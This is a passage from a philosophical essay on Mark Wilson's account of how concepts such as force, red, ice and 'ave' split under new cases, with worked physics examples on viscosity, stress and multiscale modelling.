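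Other questions have no answer within rigid-body mechanics. Suppose a square table that weighs 200 newtons stands on four legs. The forces on the legs must add up to 200 newtons and must not tip the table forwards or sideways, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Each leg could be carrying 50 newtons, or two diagonally opposite legs could be carrying 100 each and the others nothing, as happens with a wobbly table. The answer depends on how much the legs and the floor deform. Wilson gives a similar example with gears. Three gears meshed in a ring will jam because the geometry requires one of them to turn both ways at once, and engineers must then study how the parts rub and distort.

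### Stress

In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy worked out how to describe forces inside a continuous body. When a steel bar is pulled at both ends, the material on one side of an imaginary flat surface across the bar pulls on the material on the other side. The *stress* is this force divided by the surface's area. If the bar has a cross-section of one square centimetre and the pull is 1,000 newtons, the stress on a surface perpendicular to its length is 10 megapascals (MPa).

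If the imagined cut is tilted by 45 degrees, its area grows by a factor of √2, and the pull is partly perpendicular to the cut and partly along it. The stress then has a component of 5 MPa in each direction. So the force per area at a point in the bar depends on which way the cut faces. Cauchy showed that six numbers at each point are enough to calculate it for every orientation.

*F* = *ma* has to change too. A point of continuous matter has no mass, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. Cauchy's version applies to chunks of matter. You add up the stresses over a chunk's surface, add the pull of gravity on the matter inside, and set the total equal to the rate at which the chunk's momentum changes. A uniform stress doesn't accelerate the chunk, since the pulls on opposite faces cancel.

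To find the stress, engineers use a *constitutive equation*, which relates the stress in a material to how far, or how fast, the material deforms. Wilson remarks that these equations take over the role that force laws have for point masses, and that we are free to choose them within mechanics. In lightly loaded steel, stress is proportional to stretch. In air, water and many other fluids, which matter most for Wilson's claim, stress depends on the rate of deformation.

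### Viscous fluids

Put a fluid between two parallel plates, hold the lower one still and slide the upper one sideways. The fluid next to each plate moves with it, and the layers in between slide over one another at intermediate speeds. If *u* is the speed of the flow and *y* the height above the lower plate, each layer drags on the next with a sideways force per area of

τ = *μ* d*u*/d*y*,

where *μ* is the fluid's viscosity. With air in a one-millimetre gap and the plate moving at one metre per second, τ is 0.018 pascals. A plate of one square metre then feels a drag of 0.018 newtons, about the weight of two paper clips.

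Layers of a gas moving at different speeds drag on each other almost entirely because molecules cross between them carrying momentum, not because the layers rub together. Two open trains running side by side at 10 and 9 metres per second would affect each other in the same way if their crews threw sacks of coal across, 50 kilograms a second each way. The exchange would push the slower train forward with a force of 50 newtons and hold the faster one back with an equal force, although the trains never touched.

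The same reasoning gives a value for the viscosity. Suppose a horizontal plane cuts through a gas whose flow speed rises with height. The gas has *n* molecules of mass *m* per cubic metre, so its density *ρ* is *nm*. The molecules move at a mean speed v̄, much faster than the flow, and travel an average distance λ, the mean free path, between collisions.

1. At any moment half the molecules are moving downwards, with an average downward speed of v̄/2. So *n*v̄/4 of them cross each square metre of the plane every second, and just as many cross upwards.
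2. A molecule carries the flow speed of the place where it last collided, roughly a distance λ from the plane. One from above brings a sideways momentum of *m*(*u* + λ d*u*/d*y*), and one from below takes up only *m*(*u* − λ d*u*/d*y*).
3. The gas below therefore gains, per square metre per second, (*n*v̄/4) × 2*m*λ d*u*/d*y*.

This is ½*ρ*v̄λ d*u*/d*y*, and comparing it with the formula for τ gives

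*μ* ≈ ½*ρ*v̄λ.

For air at 20°C and normal pressure, *ρ* is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, v̄ is 463 metres per second and λ is about 68 nanometres. The estimated viscosity is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, and the measured value is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The agreement is slightly better than the simple derivation justifies, because two of its errors nearly cancel. Most molecules cross the plane at a slant, so on average they last collided only two-thirds of λ above or below it, which would lower the factor from ½ to ⅓. But molecules also keep some of their earlier velocity through a collision, and the full theory for hard spheres brings the factor back to 0.499. The comparison may also be circular, because many tabulated values of λ are calculated from the viscosity. An independent estimate, which takes the size of a molecule from the density of liquid nitrogen, gives a λ of about 60 nanometres and a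 viscosity of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still close.

The formula's implication for pressure is better evidence. If you pump out half the air, *ρ* halves but λ doubles, so the viscosity should stay the same. James Clerk Maxwell found this so surprising when he derived it in 1860 that he and his wife Katherine tested it at home and confirmed it. The formula also implies that a hot gas is more viscous than a cold one, since v̄ is higher. Air's viscosity rises from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ at 20°C to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ at 80°C, while water's falls by about two-thirds over the same range. In a liquid the molecules are always in contact, and momentum passes mainly through the forces between neighbours. Heat makes these forces easier to overcome. So "viscous force" covers two mechanisms, and only the one in liquids much resembles rubbing.

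De Benedetto reports Wilson's conclusion that in a viscous gas "force" denotes the net gain or loss of momentum as molecules enter and leave a fluid "particle", a radically different attribute from the force in Newton's second law. The molecules in such a "particle" keep changing. A cubic millimetre of air exchanges most of its molecules with its surroundings within about a twentieth of a second. Physicists could extend the word this far because of what Wilson calls a computational opportunity. The viscous drag on a thin layer is *μ* d²*u*/d*y*² per unit of volume, and one can add this to gravity and pressure as if it were one more force on a lump of matter. Nineteenth-century physicists could then present the equations for viscous flow as a special case of *F* = *ma*.

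### Where viscosity stops

The derivation assumed that the flow changes little over a distance λ. Engineers check this with the *Knudsen number*, which is λ divided by the size *L* of the system:

Kn = λ/*L*.

| System | Size | Mean free path | Kn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in a water pipe | 1 cm | 68 nm | 0.000007 |
| Air in a channel on a microchip | 1 µm | 68 nm | 0.07 |
| Air under a disk drive's recording head | 10 nm | 68 nm | 7 |
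| Thin air around a satellite at 400 km | 10 m | about 16 km | about 1,600 |

The viscous description of a gas is reliable when the Knudsen number, the mean free path of the molecules divided by the width of the channel, is below about 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.1 the description needs a correction, because the gas slips along the walls instead of moving with them. Above about 10 the molecules rarely collide with each other.

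When the gap *h* between the two plates is much smaller than λ, molecules fly straight from one plate to the other. Those coming down carry the upper plate's speed *U* and those going up carry none, so the drag per area is (*n*v̄/4) × *mU*, or ¼*ρ*v̄*U*, which doesn't depend on *h*. The viscous formula would give ½*ρ*v̄λ*U*/*h*, which is nearly 14 times too much for a gap of 10 nanometres. Maxwell's result about pressure also fails here, because the drag is now proportional to the density, so pumping out half the air halves it. The flow speed no longer changes gradually across the gap, so there are no layers to drag on one another, though people still speak of the drag force on the plate.

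This boundary is much tidier than any in the case of hardness. One number locates it, and a single formula carries you across it tolerably well:

τ = *μU*/(*h* + 2λ).

In a wide gap, 2λ is negligible and the formula reduces to the ordinary viscous law. In a very narrow gap, *h* is negligible instead, and substituting *μ* = ½*ρ*v̄λ gives ¼*ρ*v̄*U*.

### Friction and elastic force

Friction between solids behaves differently depending on whether they are sliding. Suppose a block presses on a table with 10 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. If you push it sideways with 2 newtons, friction resists with 2, and if you push with 4, it resists with 4. Up to the limit of 5 newtons, friction is like the force from the wire, and you calculate it by assuming the block doesn't move. Once the block slides, friction has its own roughly constant value.

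According to De Benedetto's summary, Wilson treats frictional "force" as a net effect of the underlying material's strength. Philip Bowden and David Tabor explained this effect. Two metal surfaces touch only at the tips of their bumps, which flatten until their total contact area equals the load divided by the hardness. If a steel block with a hardness of 2 gigapascals presses on a steel surface with a load of 10 newtons, that area is 0.005 square millimetres. To slide the block, you have to shear the junctions where the tips meet.

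Elastic force, on the same account, is a measure of internal stress, which also has more than one source. A stretched steel wire pulls back because its atoms are further apart than their equilibrium spacing. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because the random thermal motion of its long molecules tends to crumple them, which is why a band with a weight hanging from it shortens when you warm it.

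### Billiard balls

Philosophers have long treated the collision of billiard balls as the standard example of a simple mechanical event. Suppose one ball rolls at 1 metre per second into an identical ball at rest. We can't describe the balls as point masses, because points would have to hit each other exactly and have no surfaces to bounce off. So the textbook description uses rigid spheres. But if neither ball can deform, their velocities must change instantly, so the acceleration is infinite and *F* = *ma* has no meaning at the moment of contact.

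Textbooks get past this moment by using the conservation of momentum, which they derived earlier from Newton's laws. Wilson objects that one shouldn't "let a theorem decide what happens when an axiom proves meaningless". He also mentions the standard repair, replacing *F* = *ma* with a law about the total change of momentum over a period. Newton's own wording, that a change in motion is proportional to the force impressed, fits this repair rather well. But the repaired law still doesn't determine the outcome. If the balls leave at *v*₁ and *v*₂, conservation of momentum requires only that *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1. You also need to know how bouncy the balls are. If they separate at 95 percent of the speed at which they met, the answers are 0.025 and 0.975 metres per second. When the cue ball strikes a rack of fifteen balls that all touch each other, even momentum and bounciness together don't determine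 the outcome.

To explain the bounciness, physicists treat the balls as elastic continua. Hertz worked out in 1882 how two elastic spheres flatten against each other. On his theory the balls stay in contact for about 0.0003 seconds. A ball of 170 grams then feels an average force of nearly 600 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. For gentle collisions this is an excellent theory. In harder ones, Wilson lists what can go wrong:

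- under a sharp corner the calculated stress is infinite, so the material must flow plastically, which calls for different equations;
- shock waves can form, on which the elastic equations give two incompatible values for the stress, and physicists have had to borrow rules about entropy from thermodynamics to follow them;
- the ball can crack, and where it is very symmetrical nothing in the theory favours one direction for the crack over another;
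- the surfaces may stick or slide.

He wrote in 1989 that nobody had a complete and rigorous treatment of the collision.

To explain why a crack starts, we have to describe the atoms. Simulations usually treat atoms as point masses with forces acting between them, which is the kind of description we began by rejecting. Wilson (2006), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Formalism*, calls this the "lousy encyclopedia phenomenon". Each article refers the reader to another for the hard cases, and the references often lead back to an article the reader had already given up on.

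The loop returns to the same type of mathematics, but the explanation isn't circular, because the first point mass stood for a whole ball and the last ones stand for atoms. The loop still counts against anyone who hopes to make one of the three versions of mechanics the foundation for the others. The obvious candidate is the point-mass version, but Eisenthal notes that nobody has ever carried out such a programme, and that even getting an array of point masses to hold together as a solid takes specially chosen force laws. Modellers often choose these laws by fitting the bulk material's measured stiffness, a quantity from continuum mechanics, and otherwise take them from quantum mechanics. Wilson thinks we should expect loops if classical mechanics is a set of simplified descriptions laid over a quantum world. In a passage that Brandom quotes, he compares classical mechanics to a suit of armour,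 whose plates make little sense as a design until you see that they fit a body.

### Force as a flow of momentum

A physicist could accept all of this and still deny that "force" changes its meaning. On this view, the force on a body is always the rate at which momentum passes into it, and gravity, a bent wire and a stream of molecules are different ways of delivering that momentum. This explains why every force has the same unit, why we can add viscous drag to a gravitational pull, and why forces come in equal and opposite pairs, since whatever momentum one body gains another must lose.

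A wagon that coasts at 2 metres per second while leaking 10 kilograms of sand a second loses momentum at a rate of 20 newtons, yet it keeps its speed because no force is slowing it down. In the gas, momentum that leaves with the molecules does count as a force. Measuring momentum relative to the body's own velocity at that moment handles both cases. The sand leaves the wagon with no relative velocity, so it takes no momentum by this measure. Molecules that reach a layer of gas from faster or slower layers do have a relative velocity, so they carry momentum, as do the sacks of coal and the exhaust of a rocket.

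With this repair the reply is good, and Wilson's description of viscous force as a radically different attribute looks too strong. The uses of "force" have a common currency that the uses of "hard" lack. Nobody can say how much stiffness makes up for a given shortfall in yield stress, but a 2-newton drag exactly balances a 2-newton pull whatever produces either of them. (De Benedetto's formal reconstruction, which gives viscous force a meaning that only partly overlaps with Newton's, may therefore concede too much to Wilson.)

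Part of his argument still holds, though. The repaired definition depends on which body we choose, and in a gas that choice depends on scale. No force acts on a single molecule as it crosses the imagined plane, but a force does act across that plane on the whole layer of gas below it. Both descriptions are correct, so they differ in whether there is a force at the plane, not only in what causes it.

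The definition also leaves out some established uses. A passenger in a turning car feels a centrifugal force outwards, but no other body is supplying outward momentum. A generalized force in newton-metres isn't a rate of flow of ordinary momentum either. Hertz worried about similar cases, such as swinging a stone on a string. People say the stone pulls on your hand because of centrifugal force, which seemed to him to be just the stone's inertia under another name. In Newton's first two laws, a force causes motion and is there before it, and Hertz asked how we can "suddenly begin to speak of forces which are a consequence of motion". Eisenthal, like Hertz, traces the problem to Newton's laws, the third of which suggests a slightly different notion of force from the first two. A later principle of Jean d'Alembert's makes the difference especially clear, because it treats a body's resistance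 to acceleration as a force that balances all the others.

Hertz spent his last four years on a remedy, and died in 1894 with the book in press. He started from space, time and mass alone, and defined a force as the effect that one of two coupled systems has on the motion of the other. This works well for the bead and the wire. But when a body accelerates with nothing visible coupled to it, Hertz had to assume that it was coupled to hidden masses, and the physicist Ernst Mach complained that even simple cases would then require fantastic fictions. Kitcher (2024), reviewing *Imitation of Rigor*, reports that Wilson admires Hertz's account of the problem but rejects his remedy. The rules for different kinds of force and body conflict when a problem combines several kinds, but each rule works on the problems it was made for. A single definition doesn't settle which rule to adjust, so physicists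 decide case by case. The momentum definition has the same limitation. With it you can say what a force of 600 newtons between two billiard balls amounts to, but to calculate the 600 you still have to decide whether the balls are elastic, plastic or cracked.

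## Red, ice and the order in which cases are met

"Hardness" and "force" are partly technical words, so perhaps they split only because engineers and physicists demand so much of them. Brandom takes seriously the narrowest reading of Wilson, on which his conclusions hold only in the technical fields that supply most of his cases. He also considers a middle reading, on which any descriptive word will split once people apply it to unusual enough cases. "Red", "ice" and "bird" are good tests of the middle reading because children learn them early and apply them without instruments. Philosophers have traditionally counted the concept of red as simple, with no internal structure.

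In Wilson's example for "red", explorers on a cold, dim world find rubies that would look red on Earth. The conditions there have slightly shifted the crystal, so the stones strongly reflect the green part of the faint sunlight. As Whiting retells it, the explorers could call the stones red, green or of no fixed colour, and their earlier grasp of the word "red" doesn't determine which they should choose.

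### How a stone comes to look red

The look of a surface depends on the light, the surface and the eye together. A lamp emits an amount of light *E*(λ) at each wavelength λ, and the surface reflects a fraction *R*(λ) of it, its *reflectance*. The eye has three kinds of cone cell. Each kind adds up the light that reaches it, weighted by its own sensitivity *s*(λ):

response = ∫ *E*(λ) *R*(λ) *s*(λ) dλ.

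The eye thus reduces a spectrum to three numbers. The brain also uses the numbers from neighbouring objects, which is largely why a tomato still looks red when you carry it from daylight to lamplight.

Three numbers can't record everything about a spectrum, so surfaces with quite different reflectances can look the same. These are rounded sensitivities for two kinds of cone (the third hardly responds to any of these wavelengths):

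| | Green, 510 nm | Yellow, 580 nm | Red, 620 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave cones | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle-wave cones | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that dye A reflects half of the yellow light and nothing else, while dye B reflects half of the green and half of the red. Under a lamp that emits one unit of each colour, A produces responses of 2 and 1.5. B produces 1 + 1 = 2 and 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the two dyes look the same. Under a warmer lamp that emits half a unit of green, one of yellow and one and a half of red, A still produces 2 and 1.5, but B produces 2 and 0.75 and looks distinctly redder. Colour scientists call this effect *metamerism*. Shoppers run into it when a jacket and trousers that matched in the shop clash in the street.

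Ruby is aluminium oxide in which chromium replaces up to about one aluminium atom in a hundred. The chromium absorbs violet light near 410 nanometres and yellow-green light near 560, and most of what is left is red. Emerald also gets its colour from chromium, but the surrounding atoms act on the chromium a little less strongly than in ruby, so the absorption bands lie nearer 430 and 600 nanometres. This lets green light through and removes much of the red. Between the red gem and the green one, the second band shifts by only about 7 percent in wavelength, which lowers its energy from 2.21 to 2.07 electronvolts.

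Wilson's story is realistic in this respect, although cold is probably the wrong way to cause the shift. Cooling a ruby shrinks the crystal and moves the bands towards shorter wavelengths, away from those of emerald. Heat works better. A mixture of one part chromium oxide to nine parts aluminium oxide is red at room temperature and grey at 400°C. The story should therefore be set on a hot planet, or on one where the cold changes the crystal's structure, but the explorers will have the same trouble with "red" there.

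### Red, green or neither

Someone who calls the stones red can point out that roses don't lose their colour at night. They look grey by starlight because the eye then relies on rod cells, which come in only one kind and can't register hue. We apparently call a thing the colour it would look to a normal eye in good light, and perhaps also at an ordinary temperature on Earth. Sulphur turns almost white in liquid nitrogen, but chemists still call it yellow. The rose is a poor precedent for the stones, though, because its reflectance doesn't change at night and a torch will show that it is red, whereas the explorers will see green if they shine a torch on the stones.

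When a material's reflectance changes, we usually say that its colour has changed. Leaves turn in autumn and lobsters redden when cooked, and nobody insists that the live lobster was really red. This usage favours calling the stones green. Children born on the cold world would also call them green, and might learn the word from them. Jewellers, however, call the mineral "ruby" only when it is red and "sapphire" in most other colours, so they would class the same stone as a sapphire on the cold world and a ruby on Earth.

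Jewellers describe alexandrite as "colour-change", which is close to saying that it has no fixed colour. Like ruby and emerald, it is coloured by chromium, and its main absorption band lies between theirs. It lets through roughly balanced amounts of green and red light, so it looks green in daylight and red by candlelight. But few things would have a fixed colour if any dependence on conditions ruled it out. The red and orange ceramic tiles that laboratories use to check colour-measuring instruments shift measurably in colour when they warm by a few degrees. Laboratories still call them red and orange, and agree on a temperature for measuring them.

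Our grasp of "red" offers three conflicting guides to the stones, though Whiting says that it surely offers none. Sulphur, lobsters and alexandrite are all familiar, and each is a reasonable precedent for a different verdict. Even if the explorers measured the stones' reflectance at every wavelength and temperature, they would still have to decide which precedent to follow. They could avoid the decision by saying that the stones are green at one temperature and red at another, much as a physicist can replace "weight" with three quantities. That would be enough for a physicist, but a jeweller who could fit only one word on the label would still have to choose.

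### Lights, surfaces and gems

Milkov reports that Wilson thinks "red" usually works well and fails only in delicate cases. But even its ordinary use is less uniform than it seems. When we judge whether a surface is red, we compare it with its surroundings and allow for the lighting. A traffic signal gives out its own light, so we call it red if that light is red, whatever the lens looks like when it is off. The difference is clearest for brown. A brown surface is a dark orange one among brighter things, and nobody can make a brown traffic light, because the same light looks orange against a dark background.

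A transparent gem's colour also depends on its thickness. If one millimetre of a material passes a fraction *t* of some light, *d* millimetres pass *t*ᵈ. Suppose a liquid passes 50 percent of green light and 90 percent of red light per millimetre, and the lamp and the eye together give green ten times the weight of red. Green then outweighs red by 5 to 0.9 through one millimetre, but red outweighs green by 0.59 to 0.31 through five. Pumpkin-seed oil behaves like this, and looks green as a smear on a plate and red in the bottle. Ruby filters light too, but it also re-emits part of the light it absorbs as a deep red glow at 694 nanometres.

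Whether people call something red also depends on their purposes. In an example from the philosopher Segal, a greengrocer assures a customer that a watermelon is red. The customer takes it to an artist friend, who puts it in a still life next to a tomato because the tomato is red and the watermelon isn't. Segal uses this to set out a challenge to the idea that a predicate has an extension, a definite class of things it applies to. A natural reply is that the greengrocer means the flesh and the artist means the rind, but this doesn't work for the stones, since everyone is judging the same face of the same gem.

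### Ice without crystals

When water freezes normally, its molecules lock into a regular lattice, but if it cools fast enough, they don't have time to. A tiny droplet that cools at around a million degrees per second to below about 136 kelvin (−137°C) becomes a glass, a solid whose molecules are as disordered as a liquid's. Wilson asks whether this glass is ice. According to Whiting, he answers that our everyday notion of ice probably accepts either verdict but doesn't require one.

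Whiting presents the glass as a theoretical possibility, but laboratories now make it every day, and their vocabulary supports Wilson. Microscopists plunge thin films of protein solution into liquid ethane, which turns the water around the proteins to glass, and they call the result "vitreous ice". Biologists who preserve embryos also turn a watery solution into glass, using antifreeze compounds, but they call the method "ice-free" because to them ice means crystals, which damage cells. The two groups therefore classify very similar materials in opposite ways, each with good reason.

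Physicists who study the pure material name it partly by how they made it. Those who cool liquid water very fast call the product "hyperquenched glassy water". Others squeeze ordinary ice at 77 kelvin and about 10,000 atmospheres until its lattice collapses, then release the pressure and warm it slightly. They call the product "low-density amorphous ice". The two products have very similar structures, though one is called water and the other ice.

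People learned the word "ice" from samples that were both solid water and crystalline, and until someone made the glass they had no reason to choose between those features. One could therefore argue that the word already covered the glass, because it is solid water, or that it did not, because the glass lacks the samples' crystal structure. Only some of the usual inferences about ice hold for the glass. It is cold and solid, and its density of 0.94 grams per cubic centimetre is low enough for it to float. But it crystallises at around 150 kelvin, well below 0°C, and anyone who already calls it ice must describe that change as ice turning into ice.

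The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for this sort of exposure to cases that established use doesn't cover (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019).

### An aeroplane reaches the island

The two names for glassy water suggest that what a word applies to can depend on which cases its users met first, as it does in a thought experiment from Wilson's 1982 paper "Predicate Meets Property". In Jackman's (1999) version, from *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, an isolated people called the Druids live on an island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. One of them, Edwin, calls these creatures "aves". He believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and his use of the word fits *bird* and *flying thing* equally well.

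If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he sees it up close, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he decides that it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things besides aves can fly. "Ave" ends up applying to flying things in one history and to birds in the other. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* discusses this example and adds a case in which Edwin applies a word he already has to a plane on the ground. He comes across a crashed plane, takes it from a distance for a new house, and then learns that houses need not be wooden.

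Jackman attributes the difference to Edwin's earlier commitments. Once Edwin has called the plane an ave, it is one of his examples of an ave, and when his beliefs conflict he gives up the generalization and keeps the example. Jackman compares this to case law, where a court's early rulings constrain its later ones. Speakers don't have to behave this way. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* suggests that Edwin would more naturally stop calling the plane an ave after inspecting it, just as we take back "there's a dog" when the animal turns out to be a fox.

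The two properties have competed in real languages. Leviticus puts the bat at the end of its list of unclean birds, under a Hebrew word that covers flying creatures in general. This shows that a word can group animals by whether they fly, but not that the order in which speakers met the animals decides the grouping.

Jackman's example from zoology, which also goes back to Wilson, is closer. Around 1820 naturalists named a zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi, shade into each other and belong to the same species. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi region before reaching Zimbabwe, they would probably have kept using "Grant's zebra" as they moved south and applied it to the whole species. "Grant's zebra has striped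 feet" would then have been false, because the Zimbabwean animals don't have striped feet.

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, uses gold as an example. Platinum passed the old tests for gold, such as being malleable and dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Chemists learned to tell the two apart in the eighteenth century, when platinum was rare, and they treated it as something that people had mistaken for gold. Miners found the huge South African deposits only in the 1920s. Jackman suggests that if that platinum had entered circulation before modern chemistry, people might have counted both metals as kinds of gold, as they count two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, as jade. This example is less convincing than the zebras, because platinum is greyish white and melts some 700 degrees higher than gold, so any goldsmith would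 have noticed the difference. Jackman himself doesn't want to rest much on the details. Wilson claimed more generally that such cases arise "in virtually every case of enlargement of our world view through scientific progress", but neither example is enough to establish this.

### What "ave" meant before the plane came

In both histories Edwin is sure that he has meant the same thing by "ave" all along. His confidence is poor evidence of this, because the histories are identical until the plane arrives and he then credits his earlier self with different meanings. Perhaps the word had a fixed meaning that he had no way of knowing, but then in one of the histories he is wrong about it and just as confident. Brandom thinks that the classical picture comes from this kind of hindsight. We tidy up a word's past and construct "a mythical pre-existent commitment" that supposedly governed it throughout.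 (Wilson's mathematical model for such words is the square root of a complex number, whose value can depend on the path you take to reach it.)

In 1982 Wilson favoured the philosopher Hartry Field's idea of *partial reference*. Before the plane comes, "ave" partly refers to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. In Jackman's examples, "Some aves are tasty" is true and "Aves are found only on this island" is false, while "All aves lay eggs" has no truth value, because it is true of birds and false of flying things. When the plane arrives, the word's meaning changes without anyone noticing. Wilson thought evidence for what a word applies to should come from what speakers do at the time, or what one can reasonably extrapolate from it.

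Jackman prefers *temporal externalism*, the view that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. If the Druids go on to apply "ave" to planes, then Edwin meant *flying thing* from the start. Jackman compares this apparent backwards causation to the truth of a prediction. Someone who said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996 spoke truly, although the election that settled the matter was still to come. On this view, later use can select only among readings that earlier use left open. For example, people once applied "girl" to children of both sexes, and Jackman doesn't conclude from our present use that they were wrong.

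The view is attractive because, as Jackman (2020) points out in *Construction and continuity*, it would let people improve a disputed concept without changing the subject. But suppose the Druids had split into two villages, one that saw the plane fly and one that found it on the ground. Jackman accepts that "ave" would then have had no determinate meaning beforehand. So, oddly, what Edwin's grandmother meant depends on whether there is a second village, even if she died before anyone founded it. Jackman replies that theories which let a community's past use determine meaning have similar trouble with names that trace back to two people, but this will persuade only those who already accept such theories.

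Jussi Haukioja's *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) offers a less mysterious version, on which temporal externalism is true of a speaker and a word if the speaker is disposed to reassess her own use of the word when she learns how her community will use it later. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would then need a standing belief about "ave" that allows for events he can't foresee. That requirement seems easy to meet, since a tennis player can be ready to accept the umpire's calls without having any beliefs about what they will be.

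The order of encounters may also matter less in the long run than at first. Druids who call planes aves will eventually want a word for the ones that lay eggs, and Druids who don't will want a word for everything that flies. The two communities could end up with names for both properties and differ only in which one they call "ave". The island case is simpler than hardness in this way, because *bird* and *flying thing* are easy to tell apart once the plane has arrived.

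Before the Druids meet a plane, Wilson and Jackman disagree less than their theories suggest. Neither thinks the Druids' use of "ave" so far settles whether it applies to planes. Wilson would say that "All aves lay eggs" has no truth value, and Jackman that its truth value is not yet settled. Both would let Edwin say that some aves are tasty, since that is true whether or not "ave" comes to include planes.

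## Why words split and how the patches join

The Druids could have used "ave" for either of two properties, and which one it came to name depended on where they happened to first see a plane. Wilson thinks words in physics and engineering split for a more systematic reason. Most things have far too many parts to keep track of, so people describe them with a few well-chosen quantities, and no small set of quantities works everywhere.

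### Too many variables

A metre of railway rail weighs about 60 kilograms and contains about 6 × 10²⁶ atoms. Recording each atom's position and velocity takes six numbers per atom, or about 3 × 10²⁸ bytes, which is well over 100,000 times what the world's computers can store. A simulation would also need steps of about a femtosecond, or a million billion steps for each second simulated. An engineer who wants to know how far the rail stretches uses Hooke's law instead, in which the stretch is proportional to the pull. One number for the steel's stiffness is enough to work out that a pull of 100,000 newtons lengthens the rail by about 0.065 millimetres.

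Wilson calls this *variable reduction*, and he calls the wider practice *physics avoidance*. The second term covers the workarounds that scientists use when a calculation from first principles would be intractable or unreliable, and Ryckman warns that it does not mean avoiding physics. Whether variable reduction works depends on how the material behaves. Hooke's law works because the rail's atoms mostly stay near their places in the crystal. Erkan (2020), in *Physics Avoidance & Cooperative Semantics*, reports that Wilson calls such a circumstance a "descriptive opportunity", meaning that a fairly small number of calculable quantities can capture the main ways in which the system varies.

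These opportunities differ from one scale to another. In a passage that Erkan quotes, Wilson imagines inspecting smaller and smaller pieces of steel. From a metre down to about a tenth of a millimetre, all the pieces stretch by the same rule. Smaller pieces contain only a few crystal grains, and a grain of iron is about twice as stiff in one direction as in another. A larger piece has thousands of grains pointing every way, so the differences average out. Engineers use the term *representative volume element* for a block that typifies a material at a given scale.

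Sometimes small-scale events disrupt the large-scale rule. Years of passing trains make dislocations pile up inside the rail's grains, and the steel can turn brittle, which Hooke's law does not predict. In *Mark Wilson's "Imitation of Rigor"*, Wilson (2022) sums up engineers' policy as "don't scratch where it don't itch", meaning that they look at the lower scale only when they need to.

Engineers can't always model a system at a single scale. Bokulich's *Taming the Tyranny of Scales* gives the example of a sandy coast. Waves move grains in seconds, the grains form ripples over hours, the ripples affect sandbars that form over days, and the sandbars affect a shoreline that changes over years to millennia. The shoreline also affects where the sandbars form. A US National Science Foundation panel named this problem the "tyranny of scales" in 2006 and observed that the governing physics often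 changes with scale, so that "the models themselves must change in structure".

The simplified descriptions are clearly needed in practice, and according to Brandom, Wilson thinks they are unavoidable even in principle. One reason to agree is that even a perfect simulation of the rail would output 10²⁷ numbers, and someone would still need a way of applying "brittle" to that many atoms to learn whether the rail was brittle. The abstract of *Multiscale Modeling in Physics and Materials Science*, a talk on representative volume elements, argues similarly that structures between the atomic and everyday scales justify the continued use of large-scale theories.

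Variable reduction explains why we have so many descriptions of one material, but not why they share a vocabulary, since engineers could have coined new words for each.

### A rock at two scales

Wilson often uses a rock to show how descriptions at different scales can work together. In Kitcher's summary, a physicist wants to know whether a rock will support a building. She starts with a trial model of the stresses, adjusts it to fit what is known about the rock's interior, adds finer detail, and stops when the descriptions at different scales agree.

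In a simplified example with invented numbers, two pillars of the same height and cross-section hold up the roof of a mine. The average stress in them is 100 megapascals (MPa). One is granite, and the other is a uniform rock with a stiffness of 60 gigapascals (GPa).

1. The coarse submodel treats the granite as uniform too, also with a stiffness of 60 GPa. The roof shortens both pillars equally, so each carries 100 MPa.
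2. The fine submodel takes a small block of the granite under that stress and treats it as upright layers of equal thickness, half with a stiffness of 90 GPa and half with 30. The layers shorten together, so the stiff ones carry 150 MPa and the soft ones 50. Some grains in the stiff layers crack, which lowers the stiffness of the whole block to 40 GPa.
3. The coarse submodel now uses 40 GPa for the granite. The pillars share the load in proportion to their stiffness, so the granite's stress is 200 × 40/(40 + 60), or 80 MPa.
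4. At 80 MPa fewer grains crack. If each megapascal costs 0.2 GPa of stiffness, the fine submodel now gives 44 GPa, and the coarse one then gives 85 MPa.

After a few more rounds of calculation, the submodels settle at about 84 MPa and 43 GPa. The granite itself does not crack and heal during these rounds. Applied mathematicians call the step from the layered block to a single stiffness *homogenization*.

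In the first round, the stress at a spot inside a stiff layer is 100 MPa in the coarse submodel and 150 MPa in the fine one. These two statements contradict each other, which Bokulich notes is a problem Wilson calls "syntactic inconsistency". The contradiction does no harm here because the coarse figure is an average over many layers. Wilson told Marshall that words like "pressure" and "temperature" are adjusted in this way to the behaviour that dominates at each scale. For instance, if hot water seeps through cracks in the rock, a coarse submodel may need one temperature for a place where a fine one needs two.

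The meaning of "stress" changes only slightly in this example. A physicist can speak of "the stress averaged over a region of width *L*" and treat both figures as values of that one quantity. Wilson adds that no submodel is more correct than another. That seems right for the mine, because we need the fine submodel to predict which grains crack and the coarse one to calculate how the pillars share the roof's weight.

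The way the submodels are connected also carries information. Neither submodel contains the statement that cracks in the granite shift load onto its neighbour, yet the loop between them gives the right result. Wilson is astonished by how many facts a system of reasoning can capture without stating them anywhere. He suggests that in everyday life we use the words "true" and "refers" to make such connections. For example, we ask what becomes true of the whole rock if its grains recrystallize, and answer that the granite has turned into gneiss. For Wilson, then, we use "true" to correct local words like "pressure", and it is not a local word itself.

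### From settled use to a new patch

The modellers of the rock know that they are adjusting their words. More often, words shift without anyone noticing, which Wilson calls *property dragging*. The flow of air over a glider's wing is a good example because each stage is easy to see. Brandom cites Ludwig Prandtl's theory of such flows as a typical case of patches with a layer between them.

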